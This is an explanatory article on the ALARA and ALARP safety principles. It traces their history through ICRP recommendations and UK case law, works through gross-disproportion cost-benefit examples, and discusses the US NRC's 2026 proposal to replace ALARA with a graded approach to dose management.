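# ALARA and ALARP: reducing risk as low as reasonably achievable or practicable

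## What do ALARA and ALARP require, and where did they come from?

ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") are standards for how far an organisation must reduce the risks it creates. ALARA is used in radiation protection and applies to the doses that workers, patients and the public receive from X-ray machines, nuclear plants and other sources. ALARP is part of UK safety law and covers almost every hazard that arises from work, from unguarded machinery to chemical plants. Under both, an organisation must do more than meet a limit. For example, a hospital that keeps its radiographers below the legal dose limit must keep lowering their doses until a further reduction would no longer be reasonable.

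### Why a dose limit cannot settle the matter

Early radiation protection had little need for such a rule because its practitioners believed in a safe dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded in 1928, issues the recommendations that underlie virtually all national radiation rules. Its first recommendations restricted the working hours of medical staff, and ICRP now estimates that these restrictions allowed doses of about 1,000 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of dose weighted for biological effect) a year. The recommendations of 1934 implied a safe threshold at about ten times today's annual limit for workers. If such a threshold exists, nobody who stays below a limit set beneath it is harmed, and money spent on lowering doses further is wasted.

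By 1954 support for the threshold was fading. Researchers had found excess cancers among American radiologists and the first signs of excess leukaemia among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. ICRP accepted that nobody could demonstrate whether a threshold existed for such effects. Radiation protection came to rely instead on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk.

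ICRP puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at around 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv). A worker who receives 20 mSv in a year, ICRP's current average limit, takes on a risk of about 1 in 1,000. At 10 mSv the risk is 1 in 2,000, and at 1 mSv, the limit for the public, it is 1 in 20,000. The risk is zero only at zero dose. *Principles of Radiological Protection*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, says the model leaves no clear division between safety and danger.

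A limit anywhere above zero thus permits some harm, and a dose just under it is hardly less risky than a dose just over it. The limit fixes where exposure becomes unlawful, but it cannot tell a hospital when to stop reducing. Taken alone, the model gives a reason to continue down to zero, which for most uses of radiation would mean giving them up. ALARA supplies the missing stopping rule. (Critics dispute the model at low doses, a dispute that figures in US regulators' plan to drop ALARA.)

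### From "lowest possible" to "reasonably achievable"

ICRP took more than twenty years to settle on the wording of that rule. Its 1950 recommendations, published in 1951, called for every effort to reduce exposures "to the lowest possible level". Taken literally, this would have required reductions to continue until the machine was switched off. Cho (2017), in *Reasonableness in the implementation of the ALARA principle*, reads the phrase as an admission that staying within the limit no longer guaranteed the absence of risk. ICRP's own history attributes the phrase to its 1954 recommendations, but Cho traces it to the 1950 text, as does Yeung (2019) in *The "As Low As Reasonably Achievable" (ALARA) principle*.

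The next versions were less strict. In 1955 ICRP asked for "the lowest practicable level", and in 1959 for doses "as low as practicable". With this change, ICRP accepted that the activity itself had value, so protection should not make it impossible. Cho calls the change a compromise between possible harm and social benefit. In 1966 the wording became "as low as is readily achievable", with economic and social considerations taken into account. Users of radiation could now also weigh the effort of reducing a dose against the reduction in risk.

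The word "readily" was weak because it suggests that difficulty alone excuses leaving a measure out. ICRP replaced it with "reasonably" in 1973, in a report that also proposed putting a monetary value on collective dose, so that planners could compare the harm avoided directly with the cost of avoiding it. This was perhaps the largest concession, because the stopping point now depended openly on what a reduction in harm was worth. The phrase dates from that report, although Yeung and others date ALARA to 1977, when ICRP made the phrase part of its general system of dose limitation.

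The hope of deciding what is reasonable by calculation alone did not last. In the 1980s, ICRP added methods for scoring and ranking several factors, and from the late 1990s it encouraged the people affected to take part in decisions. In Cho's account, keeping exposures ALARA remains essentially a matter of judgement that draws on quantitative criteria, qualitative criteria and field experience.

### The three principles of radiation protection

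ALARA does not stand alone. In ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), also known as Publication 103, it is the second of three principles:

- **Justification.** Any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm.
- **Optimisation of protection.** The likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their individual doses should all be as low as reasonably achievable, taking into account economic and societal factors.
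- **Application of dose limits.** The total dose to any individual from regulated sources should not exceed ICRP's limits. This applies to planned exposures only, and not to patients undergoing medical procedures.

A use of radiation must be justified before protection is optimised, so low doses do not make a pointless use acceptable. ICRP describes the aim of optimisation as the best level of protection under the prevailing circumstances, the one that maximises the margin of benefit over harm. This is not necessarily the level that gives the smallest dose.

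Such a calculation can be unfair to individuals, because the cheapest way to lower the total dose at a plant might be to give a few workers most of it. ICRP therefore adds dose constraints, which are ceilings on what one source may give one person, usually set below the dose limit. Planners should reject any option that would exceed the constraint. If a dose later exceeds it anyway, that is a reason to investigate but does not by itself call for regulatory action. Optimisation, unlike the dose limits, also applies in emergencies and to exposures that already exist when someone has to decide about them, such as radon gas in houses.

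The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues the main international standards for nuclear safety, has a matching principle, called optimisation. Its Fundamental Safety Principles of 2006 require the highest level of safety that operators can reasonably achieve. The IAEA's principle resembles ICRP's because the agency's governing body has decided that its Basic Safety Standards must take ICRP's recommendations into account.

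### Edwards v National Coal Board

The British standard arose separately, from claims for compensation after industrial accidents. From the late nineteenth century Parliament imposed safety duties on employers, some absolute and others qualified. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* (Gilles, 2002) explains that a duty to act "so far as practicable" came to mean taking every feasible precaution, whatever it cost, while "so far as reasonably practicable" allowed employers to take cost into account. ICRP had used the word "practicable" to soften its advice in 1955, but in a British statute it set the stricter of these two standards.

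It was unclear how much room "reasonably practicable" allowed until *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A timberman at a colliery was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was an undetected "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. His widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, unless the owner could show that this was not reasonably practicable.

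The Coal Board argued that, because such defects gave no sign, the only protection would be to prop or line every road in every mine, and that this would be an impossible burden. The widow's lawyers answered that cost was no defence and that the court should not admit evidence of it. The trial judge found for the Board.

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision but did not accept that cost was irrelevant. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", and that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The defence succeeds if the owner can show a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must weigh the two before the accident.

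The Board lost because it had not shown that the cost of supporting the road was disproportionate to the risk. According to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), its officials had never considered whether supporting this road was reasonably practicable, although more than half the existing roads already had artificial support. The Board had also brought too little evidence of risk or cost for any court to compare the two. The court put the burden of proof on the Board and did not decide whether timbering the road was worth the money.

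The judges disagreed about which roads to consider when weighing the risk against the cost of preventing it. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where the man died, which was four hundred yards long and already secured along about half its length. Asquith thought the comparison should include all the Board's travelling roads, since nobody could predict where a glassy slant would occur. Lord Justice Tucker looked primarily at the particular place, but would have let the Board show that it had a programme for securing its roads in order of priority. The choice can decide a case, because propping two hundred yards of tunnel costs far less than propping every road in a national coal industry.

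Five years later, a mine owner won under the same test. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a rare and undetectable fault in the roof of a gypsum mine had killed a miner. The House of Lords, then the highest court, found that precautions throughout the mine were not reasonably practicable. Gilles recounts that no such fault had appeared there for twenty years, and that Lord Reid thought props would have given only partial protection, at considerable expense, and created a false sense of security.

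### From the courts to the 1974 Act

Parliament reused the phrase "reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the foundation of modern British safety law. Most duties in the Act require the duty holder, the person or organisation responsible for controlling a risk, to do what is reasonably practicable. The casebook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that the older cases still guide the meaning of the phrase, although the Act's general duties give an injured person no right to sue. The national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), enforces the Act along with local authorities.

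The statute uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP, but risk specialists prefer the term ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, and takes its definition of both from Asquith's judgment. It also accepts that a risk can be ALARP and still occasionally kill someone.

### The three regions of tolerability

*Edwards* provided a way to weigh a single precaution, but it set no limit on the risk that could remain if every further precaution was too expensive. HSE addressed this with a framework it first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended to all work hazards in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The framework divides risk into three regions, with guideline boundaries for an individual's yearly risk of death.

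| Region | Workers | Public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, save for exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the duty holder has assessed the risk, reduced it ALARP and keeps it under review |
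| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable", when society will live with it in return for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly. Cheap and effective precautions are still required even in the bottom region.

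The upper boundary is generous. A worker who faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for forty years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. The consultancy Risktec explains that HSE chose the figure because it approximated the risk that high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced. HSE concedes that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the upper limit and nearly fifty times the broadly acceptable level. For an industry between the two boundaries, almost all of what it must do to reduce risk depends on the ALARP duty.

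The numbers are also guidelines that public concern can override. The yearly risk of death from gas in the home averaged 1 in 1,510,000 in the late 1990s, which is inside the lowest region. HSE still pursued enforcement, partly because some deaths occurred where landlords had avoided the cost of simple safety checks. HSE proposed a separate test for accidents that could kill many people at once, under which an event killing fifty or more at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

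### Where the two standards differ

ALARA and ALARP now look much alike in outline, each with a ceiling on risk and a duty to keep reducing risk below it. They differ most in legal force. ICRP can only recommend, and ALARA binds an operator only in the form that a treaty, directive or national law gives it. Around 2000, Van Heuverswyn's *Legal uncertainty of safety principles such as ALARA* found that those forms varied widely. A French decree required exposures "as low as possible", with no mention of reasonableness. The British radiation regulations of 1985 used "so far as reasonably practicable", so in Britain ALARA gets its legal force from the ALARP wording.

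Courts have also disagreed about whether ALARA is a duty of conduct, which cannot by itself make an operator liable, or a duty of result, which an operator can breach while staying within every dose limit. In most of the American decisions that Van Heuverswyn reviewed, the courts took the first view. They reasoned that ALARA is a sound professional philosophy but too vague for a jury to apply as the minimum standard of care, and that allowing juries to apply it would let each one set its own nuclear safety standard.

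The burden of proof also differs. ICRP's principle requires a balance between benefit and harm but does not specify who must prove that the balance is right. Under ALARP, the duty holder must adopt a measure unless it can show gross disproportion. A precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents could therefore fail an even-handed ALARA calculation and still be compulsory under ALARP.

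ICRP's principle covers only ionising radiation, but it also applies outside work, for example to radon in a private house. The term ALARA has spread beyond radiation, and Van Heuverswyn notes that the Netherlands refers to it in its policy on environmental licences. ALARP applies to hazards of every kind, provided that they arise from work. The two principles also control different quantities. Radiation protection can usually manage dose, which instruments measure and the LNT model converts into risk. A duty holder under the 1974 Act must often estimate the risk directly, including the chance of accidents that have never happened.

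## How is it decided that a further safety measure is not reasonable?

The duty holder usually starts an ALARP decision by comparing its precautions with good practice. If that does not settle the matter, it lists what else it could do, estimates what each measure would cost and how much risk it would remove, and then applies the gross disproportion test.

### Good practice comes first

Good practice means the standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a duty holder applies them properly to a relevant case. They can come from HSE guidance, technical standards or trade bodies. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) also includes unwritten practices that are well established in an industry. Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status. If prosecutors prove that a company did not follow the relevant part of a code,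 the court will find the company at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

A recognised standard settles most cases because HSE has already considered the risk, the cost and the technical feasibility of the controls, and consulted employers, unions and suppliers. For example, the owner of a workshop with a bench saw fits the guard that the standard describes, without having to estimate how many injuries it would prevent. A duty holder may use a different method if it can show that the method works at least as well, but it cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue for less protection.

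HSE enforces good practice, which may be less strict than best practice. If a few companies adopt a stricter standard, HSE does not enforce it against the others until it has evaluated the standard and recognised it as good practice. Good practice can become stricter over time as controls become cheaper or evidence of harm accumulates. New plants must meet current good practice, but the owner of an old plant must upgrade only as far as is reasonably practicable, so two plants with the same hazard can lawfully have different safeguards.

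### Listing further measures

Good practice may be missing or incomplete when a technology is new, when hazards combine in ways the standard does not cover, or when one accident could kill many people. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduced the operator's task to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE expected most operators to find something more they could do short of closing the plant.

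Judgement is often enough to decide whether a further measure is reasonable. A cheap measure that removes a large risk is plainly required, and a very expensive one that barely changes the risk is not. Where an accident could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is unlikely.

The operator must adopt every measure that is reasonably practicable, and may not choose a less protective option because it is much cheaper. It must also subtract any risk that a measure creates from the measure's benefit. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn guide for major hazards, gives the example of a site that replaces bulk storage of a dangerous chemical with drums. The drums make the neighbours safer but expose the workers who change them to a new risk.

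A formal calculation is for the cases that remain unclear. Even then, HSE treats the result as one consideration among several.

### Two rules for when to stop

ICRP's cost-benefit method expresses both protection and radiation dose in money. For each option, the planner takes the cost of protection, X, and the collective dose that remains, S, which is the sum of everyone's doses. The planner multiplies S by α, a money value per unit of collective dose, and chooses the option with the lowest total, X + αS. This means adding protection as long as the next step costs less than α times the collective dose it averts.

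The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission values each person-rem averted at $5,200, so a shield that averts 10 person-rem over its life is worth up to $52,000. ICRP estimates a 5% chance of serious harm per sievert (100 rem), or 1 in 2,000 per person-rem. At that rate, the US value is equivalent to spending up to about $10 million to prevent one case.

Under the UK rule, the duty holder assesses each measure separately and must adopt it unless it costs more than the disproportion factor times the money value of the harm it prevents.

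| | ICRP's cost-benefit rule | UK gross disproportion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Choose the option with the lowest X + αS | Adopt the measure unless C > D × B |
| Most that a further measure may cost before it can be left out | α × the dose it averts | D × the value of the harm it prevents |
| Extra weight on safety | None, beyond any included in α | The factor D, normally above 1 |

If D is 1, the UK rule requires a measure unless its cost exceeds its benefit, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It then stops requiring further measures at the same point as ICRP's rule, if both use the same value for harm. If D is 3, the duty holder must pay for a measure that costs up to three times the value of its benefit.

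### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a chemical plant has 25 years left to run, and each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people. The expected number of deaths over the plant's life is 20 × 25 ÷ 100,000, or 0.005. At £2 million per death prevented, removing the hazard is worth £10,000. The operator could remove it completely for £60,000, six times the benefit.

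| Yearly chance of explosion | Expected deaths | Benefit of removing the hazard | Required at D = 1? | At D = 3? | At D = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | £10,000 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | £100,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The £2 million is the total that many people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, a figure taken from the appraisal of road schemes. The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) adjusts this for inflation to about £2.5 million in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). Using £2.5 million would not change any answer in the table.

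This example is adapted from one in HSE's draft *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004). HSE's version also counted 40 major and 200 minor injuries. Valuing each death at £1.25 million, HSE calculated a benefit of £8,200. It thought a disproportion factor above 10 was unlikely, so the operator might have to spend up to about £82,000.

The bottom row of the table matters because nobody can measure the frequency of an accident that has never happened. HSE's guide for major hazards accepts that such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold error changes the answer as much as raising the disproportion factor from 1 to 10. Under the 2004 checklist, operators should therefore vary their assumptions. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost less than three times the permitted level is not compelling evidence against the measure. In the example, £60,000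 is only twice what a disproportion factor of 3 allows, so HSE could still require the measure.

### Which costs and benefits count

The operator may count its own spending on installation, operation, training and maintenance, as well as production lost during a shutdown needed only to fit the measure. It may not count costs that fall on other people, or the price of a version more luxurious than safety requires. If a shutdown only delays production, as when oil stays in the field until work on a platform ends, the oil does not count as a loss. If the decision depends on lost production, the operator should show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not change the result.

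The benefits include deaths, injuries and illness prevented and, where relevant, the avoided costs of evacuation and decontamination. Savings to the operator, such as avoided damage to its plant, are normally subtracted from the cost rather than added to the benefit. This affects the result because the factor multiplies only the benefit. Suppose the £60,000 measure, which has a benefit of £10,000, also saves £20,000 in expected plant damage. Subtracting the saving from the cost gives £40,000 against £10,000, a ratio of 4. Adding it to the benefit gives £60,000 against £30,000, a ratio of 2. At a factor of 3, the measure is required only if the saving is added to the benefit.

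HSE does not require operators to count the reputation or customers they might lose in a disaster. UKOPA points out in its comments on the checklist that these losses can dominate the analysis, so an operator acting purely in its own interest may sometimes have reason to spend more on safety than the official calculation suggests.

Discounting also favours safety, because HSE's checklist sets a lower rate for future health and safety benefits (at most 1.5% a year) than for future costs (at least 3.5%). At those rates, £100 of safety benefit 25 years from now counts as £69 today, while £100 of cost counts as £42.

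The test is objective, as the consultancy Arinite explains in *How much is enough?*, so it does not depend on what a particular employer can afford. A company cannot reject a measure because it is short of money, and even a rich company need not buy one whose cost is grossly disproportionate.

### How large the factor is

There is no official formula. HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and inspectors must decide case by case. In its submission to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE proposed its best-known figures: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Its nuclear inspectors took these as a starting point, and its major hazards inspectors used similar rules of thumb.

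On these figures, the £60,000 measure would be required if the 20 people at risk were neighbours who already faced a high risk, but not if they were all workers.

The withdrawn guide for major hazards based the factor on where a risk fell within the regions of tolerability. It was at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for a risk close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. UKOPA's 2026 guide avoids setting separate values for the risks in between by recommending 10 to all its members, unless they have already set their own.

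The factor rises with risk because cost should matter less as the danger grows. Above the upper limit, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, which amounts to an infinite factor. If the factor stayed at 1 up to that limit, a tiny increase in risk could turn an ordinary cost-benefit decision into a nearly unlimited duty. A rising factor makes the change less abrupt, although HSE admitted that it did not know how steeply the factor should rise. In the explosion example, a higher accident frequency would therefore increase both the benefit of the measure and the factor applied to that benefit.

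### Removing an existing safeguard

"Reverse ALARP" is the argument that an operator may remove a safeguard when the money saved is grossly disproportionate to the risk added. Suppose the plant already has the system that prevents the explosion, and upkeep costs £5,000 a year. Removing it would save £125,000 over 25 years and add a risk valued at £10,000. The savings are 12.5 times the added risk, so the operator could argue that it need not keep the system even if the threshold for gross disproportion is a factor of 10.

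HSE's guide for major hazards describes relaxing controls as exceptional. Its examples are cases where the facts have changed, such as new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or a large fall in the number of people at risk. Saving money is not one of the examples. HSE does let a company that has voluntarily exceeded the accepted standard return to it. This makes sense, because companies would otherwise have a reason never to exceed it.

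This position is cautious, but it is hard to derive from the test. Given the same figures, an operator without the system could decline to install it, while a neighbour that already had it could not switch it off. The better defence is perhaps practical. Operators can usually find a saving when budgets are tight, and a series of removals, each justified by its own uncertain estimate, could leave a plant much less safe than anyone intended.

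### The case for leaning towards safety

Uncertainty is the strongest reason for a factor above 1. Suppose the operator's best estimate for the explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, but 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are equally likely. The average of the three is about 1 in 27,000, nearly four times the best estimate, because a risk ten times higher adds far more expected deaths than a risk ten times lower removes. A factor of 3 or 4 would roughly correct for this, but the operator could use the average instead, and HSE already asks for cautious estimates. Applying a factor of 10 to a cautious estimate may count the same uncertainty twice.

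Aversion to disasters is a weaker reason. Many people regard one explosion that kills 20 as worse than 20 separate fatal accidents, and HSE gives more weight to hazards that could kill many people at once. But in its guidance for chemical sites, HSE said that researchers had questioned adding a mathematical penalty for larger accidents, and that it preferred inspectors to use the expected number of deaths without one.

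It also matters who bears the risk. If an operator leaves a measure out, it keeps the money while its workers and neighbours face the danger. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't account for this, so a company could use it to justify saving £60,000 by leaving other people with a risk valued at £50,000. This argument is most persuasive for neighbours, who may gain nothing from the plant. The Sizewell figures are only partly consistent with it, since the factor for low risks to the public is lower than the one for workers.

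The operator usually makes the estimates and has a reason to overstate costs and understate benefits. Weighting the comparison in favour of safety offsets some of that bias.

These arguments support some margin above 1, but none of them leads to 10 in particular.

### The objections

The main economic objection to gross disproportion is that the same money could prevent more deaths elsewhere. With a factor of 10 and a value of £2 million per death prevented, an operator may have to spend £20 million for each expected death it prevents. A road scheme that only just passes at £2 million per death could prevent ten deaths for the same money. However, a chemical company excused from a safety measure will not give the savings to the roads, so the objection is more serious when one organisation pays for both, or when the extra cost delays something that would itself reduce risk. Nuclear Engineering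 International, a trade magazine, reports a similar criticism from the UK government's nuclear regulatory review, which found that the industry cuts local risks without considering the risks of inaction and poor delivery.

The legal objection is that *Edwards* was a civil case and older than the 1974 Act, as *Legislation and proportionality*, in the safety magazine SHP, points out, whereas a company that breaches the Act can face prosecution. The phrase "gross disproportion" also does not come from the Act. Defenders can answer that Parliament chose words in 1974 that the courts had already interpreted.

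The Supreme Court cast doubt on that interpretation in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about hearing loss among knitting workers. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, quotes the court calling the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". On this view, an employer need only show that it did all that was reasonably practicable, without also showing gross disproportion. But *Baker* was also a civil claim under an older statute, the Factories Act 1961, so it has the same weakness as *Edwards* when applied to the 1974 Act. HSE has kept the gross disproportion test in its guidance.

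*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), produced by a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. It asked the government to settle the matter through regulations under the 1974 Act. The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that only 10 had progressed significantly by the end of September, and that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

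HSE is meanwhile reviewing the ALARP guidelines it wrote for inspectors in 2001, but does not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework (HSE, 2025). The proposed test would probably make it easier to leave out the £60,000 measure in the example. It is unclear how much easier, because the recommended wording contains no ratio and a regulator could still decide that paying six times the benefit is proportionate when the risk is high.

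## Does the principle have a stopping point, and why are US regulators dropping ALARA?

In theory, ALARA has a stopping point. Under ICRP's formula, it is reached when the next protective step would cost more than the dose reduction is worth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material, has published a value for that reduction, the $5,200 per person-rem mentioned earlier. But in July 2026 it proposed to delete ALARA from its regulations because it had concluded that licensees were often reducing doses well past the point where this was reasonable.

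### How a balancing test turns into continual reduction

Critics first object to the word "reasonable". US licensees must make every reasonable effort to keep doses low, but the regulations do not define when they have done enough. Since the LNT model assumes that no dose is safe, some risk always remains, and an inspector who asks for one more shield can always name a benefit. The licensee may reply that the shield is not worth its price, but it would be defending that judgement against the body that can penalise it, and buying the shield may well be cheaper than arguing. Once several plants have bought one, the shield starts to look like normal practice and becomes the baseline for the next request.

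In its proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC similarly found that the test of reasonableness had gradually become an expectation that licensees would use any available means to reduce dose, and that the vague duty invited selective or inconsistent enforcement. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, regards ALARA as a sound process of weighing costs and benefits that often becomes "dose minimization" in practice, according to Zhang (2026) in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*.

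The most concrete evidence is the NRC's finding that licensees' own benchmarks for what they will pay to avert a person-rem vary widely and generally exceed the NRC's value by a significant margin. Suppose a robot costing $30,000 would spare a maintenance crew 2 person-rem. That is $15,000 per person-rem, almost three times the NRC's value, so by that value the crew should do the work themselves, but a plant with a benchmark of $20,000 per person-rem would buy the robot.

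High benchmarks show that operators go further than the NRC's figure requires, but don't establish that they do so because they fear inspectors. A plant may pay extra to keep its skilled welders far enough below the annual limit to work all year, or to reassure its staff, and would still do so without ALARA. Figures other than $5,200 are also defensible. The British test, with a disproportion factor of 3 for workers, would require the $30,000 robot.

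### From the 2021 defence to the 2026 proposal

The NRC had defended ALARA only five years earlier, in 2021, when it rejected three petitions to abandon the LNT model. The petitions, filed in 2015, relied partly on hormesis, the theory that low doses of radiation are good for people. They asked the NRC to remove ALARA, double the workers' limit from 5 to 10 rem a year (1 rem is 10 mSv), and raise the public limit a hundredfold to match. The NRC found no compelling evidence for hormesis and noted that none of the authoritative scientific advisory bodies supported it as a basis for regulation. It answered complaints about the cost of ALARA by explaining that licensees had to take reasonable measures to track and, if necessary, reduce exposures, but did not have to reach the lowest possible dose or use every possible method.

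President Trump reopened the question on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC eighteen months to revise its regulations. The order's aims include raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It told the NRC to reconsider the LNT model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. According to Zhang, the order said the two lack a sound scientific basis and produce irrational results, such as making plants protect people against doses below natural background levels. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) called the exposure models "flawed".

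The Energy Department acted before the NRC, rewriting its radiation rules in 2025 without a public rulemaking. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, confirms that the department has stopped using ALARA. The department's rules cover its own reactors and some that contractors run, including those in its pilot programme for new designs. The NRC's decision affects far more people, because its rules also apply to hospitals and universities.

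The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026 and accepted comments until 31 August. More than 550 people joined a public meeting on 10 August, and several complained that they had too little time to respond to such a large change. The NRC refused general requests for an extension because it thought a delay would endanger its timetable under the order (Nuclear News, *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, 2026). The order's deadline was 23 November, the same date an NRC schedule had given for the final rule before the proposal slipped from April to July. The rule was still a proposal when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) covered it in late August, and the final text may differ from the July version.

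The NRC still regards its 2021 description of ALARA as correct, but it did not simply restate it more firmly. It argues that a clarification would not last, because overcautious habits had developed under the name of ALARA. This argument has some support, since the 2021 decision was itself a clarification and, by the NRC's account, the problem persisted. But the NRC could also have kept the term and attached the $5,200 figure to it, which would have tested whether the problem came from the principle or only from the lack of a number.

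### What the NRC concluded about low doses

The order invited the NRC to give up the linear model, and the NRC declined. It acknowledged that the model is uncertain at low doses but found no alternative with enough scientific support to replace it.

Much of the uncertainty is statistical. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. Under the NRC's risk estimate, if 10,000 people each received 1 rem, 5 more would die of cancer, on top of about 2,000. That total typically varies by about 40 through chance alone. Even if researchers knew the normal death rate exactly, they would need about two and a half million people with the same dose for the predicted excess to be twice the random variation. Small differences in smoking or diet could still hide the excess.

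Biology does not settle the dispute either. Cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, so the true risk could be smaller than a straight line predicts. But the NRC's staff judged in 2012 that a threshold was unlikely, because it would require either that repair be totally effective at low doses or that a single track of radiation through a cell be harmless. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose exposure studies, which concluded that if a threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem.

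That conclusion ruled out the simplest replacement for ALARA, a "go/no-go" system in which a licensee need only show that doses are below the limit. Regulators can set a limit below the dose at which skin burns and similar injuries begin, but the NRC found no scientific basis for such a limit for cancer. Some of the newer evidence points towards stricter rules. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a body chartered by Congress, has recommended cutting the yearly limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem to 5, because cataracts may develop at lower doses than scientists had thought. The NRC considers these findings preliminary and has not changed the limit.

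The NRC's position is awkward because the executive order attacked ALARA for resting on the linear model, yet the NRC has kept the model and proposes to remove the principle. The NRC says it objects to how people applied the principle, not to the science beneath it. This defence would be more convincing if it had described the remaining limits more carefully. In its press release, the NRC (2026) describes them as "well below levels associated with known health effects". That is easier to defend for the public limit of 0.1 rem a year than for the workers' limit of 5 rem, which is five times the highest threshold consistent with the 2020 analysis. Under the linear model, receiving 5 rem in one year adds a 1 in 400 risk of a fatal cancer later in life.

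### The graded approach to dose management

The NRC would replace ALARA with a requirement for a "graded approach to dose management", under which licensees take progressively stronger precautions as doses pass fixed thresholds. It gives these examples for workers:

| Expected dose to a worker | What applies |
|---|---|
| Any level | Radiation surveys, access controls, signs and labels, where the hazard calls for them |
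| Above 0.1 rem a year | Training in radiation protection |
| Above 0.5 rem a year | Monitoring of the individual's dose |
| Above 5 rem a year | Work only under special procedures for exceeding the annual limit |

With these thresholds, a manager can tell exactly when a worker needs training or a dosimeter. But most of the requirements already exist, and none of them determines whether a plant should buy the robot. For that decision, the NRC plans to issue guidance that would let a licensee leave out a measure if it costs more than $5,200 per person-rem averted, provided that doses stay within the limits.

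This is essentially ICRP's cost-benefit rule with a fixed value for α, so the NRC can argue, with some justification, that it is restoring ALARA's original intent. The NRC also says the new system meets the IAEA's requirement for optimisation, which it says superseded ALARA. But the IAEA's glossary defines optimisation as the process of finding the level of protection that keeps exposures as low as reasonably achievable, so other countries may question whether the NRC has abolished anything more than the name.

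One change is in the purpose of reducing doses. ICRP values lowering a worker's yearly dose from 3 rem to 1 because it lowers that worker's risk of cancer. The NRC defines its graded approach as a way to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit, and a worker at 3 rem is already well below it. For doses to the public, the NRC argues explicitly that reductions below the limit are not in themselves necessary for safety and serve only to preserve a margin. Much will depend on whether licensees must look for measures that cost less than $5,200 per person-rem or may just use the figure to justify leaving a measure out. The guidance would come after the rule and describe only one acceptable method, so licensees could propose others.

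A licensee could skip the cost-benefit analysis for public exposure if the projected dose was below 25 millirem (0.025 rem) a year, a quarter of the public limit. The NRC considers this safe because licensees usually calculate the dose to an imaginary person who lives and eats where exposure is highest, so real doses are lower.

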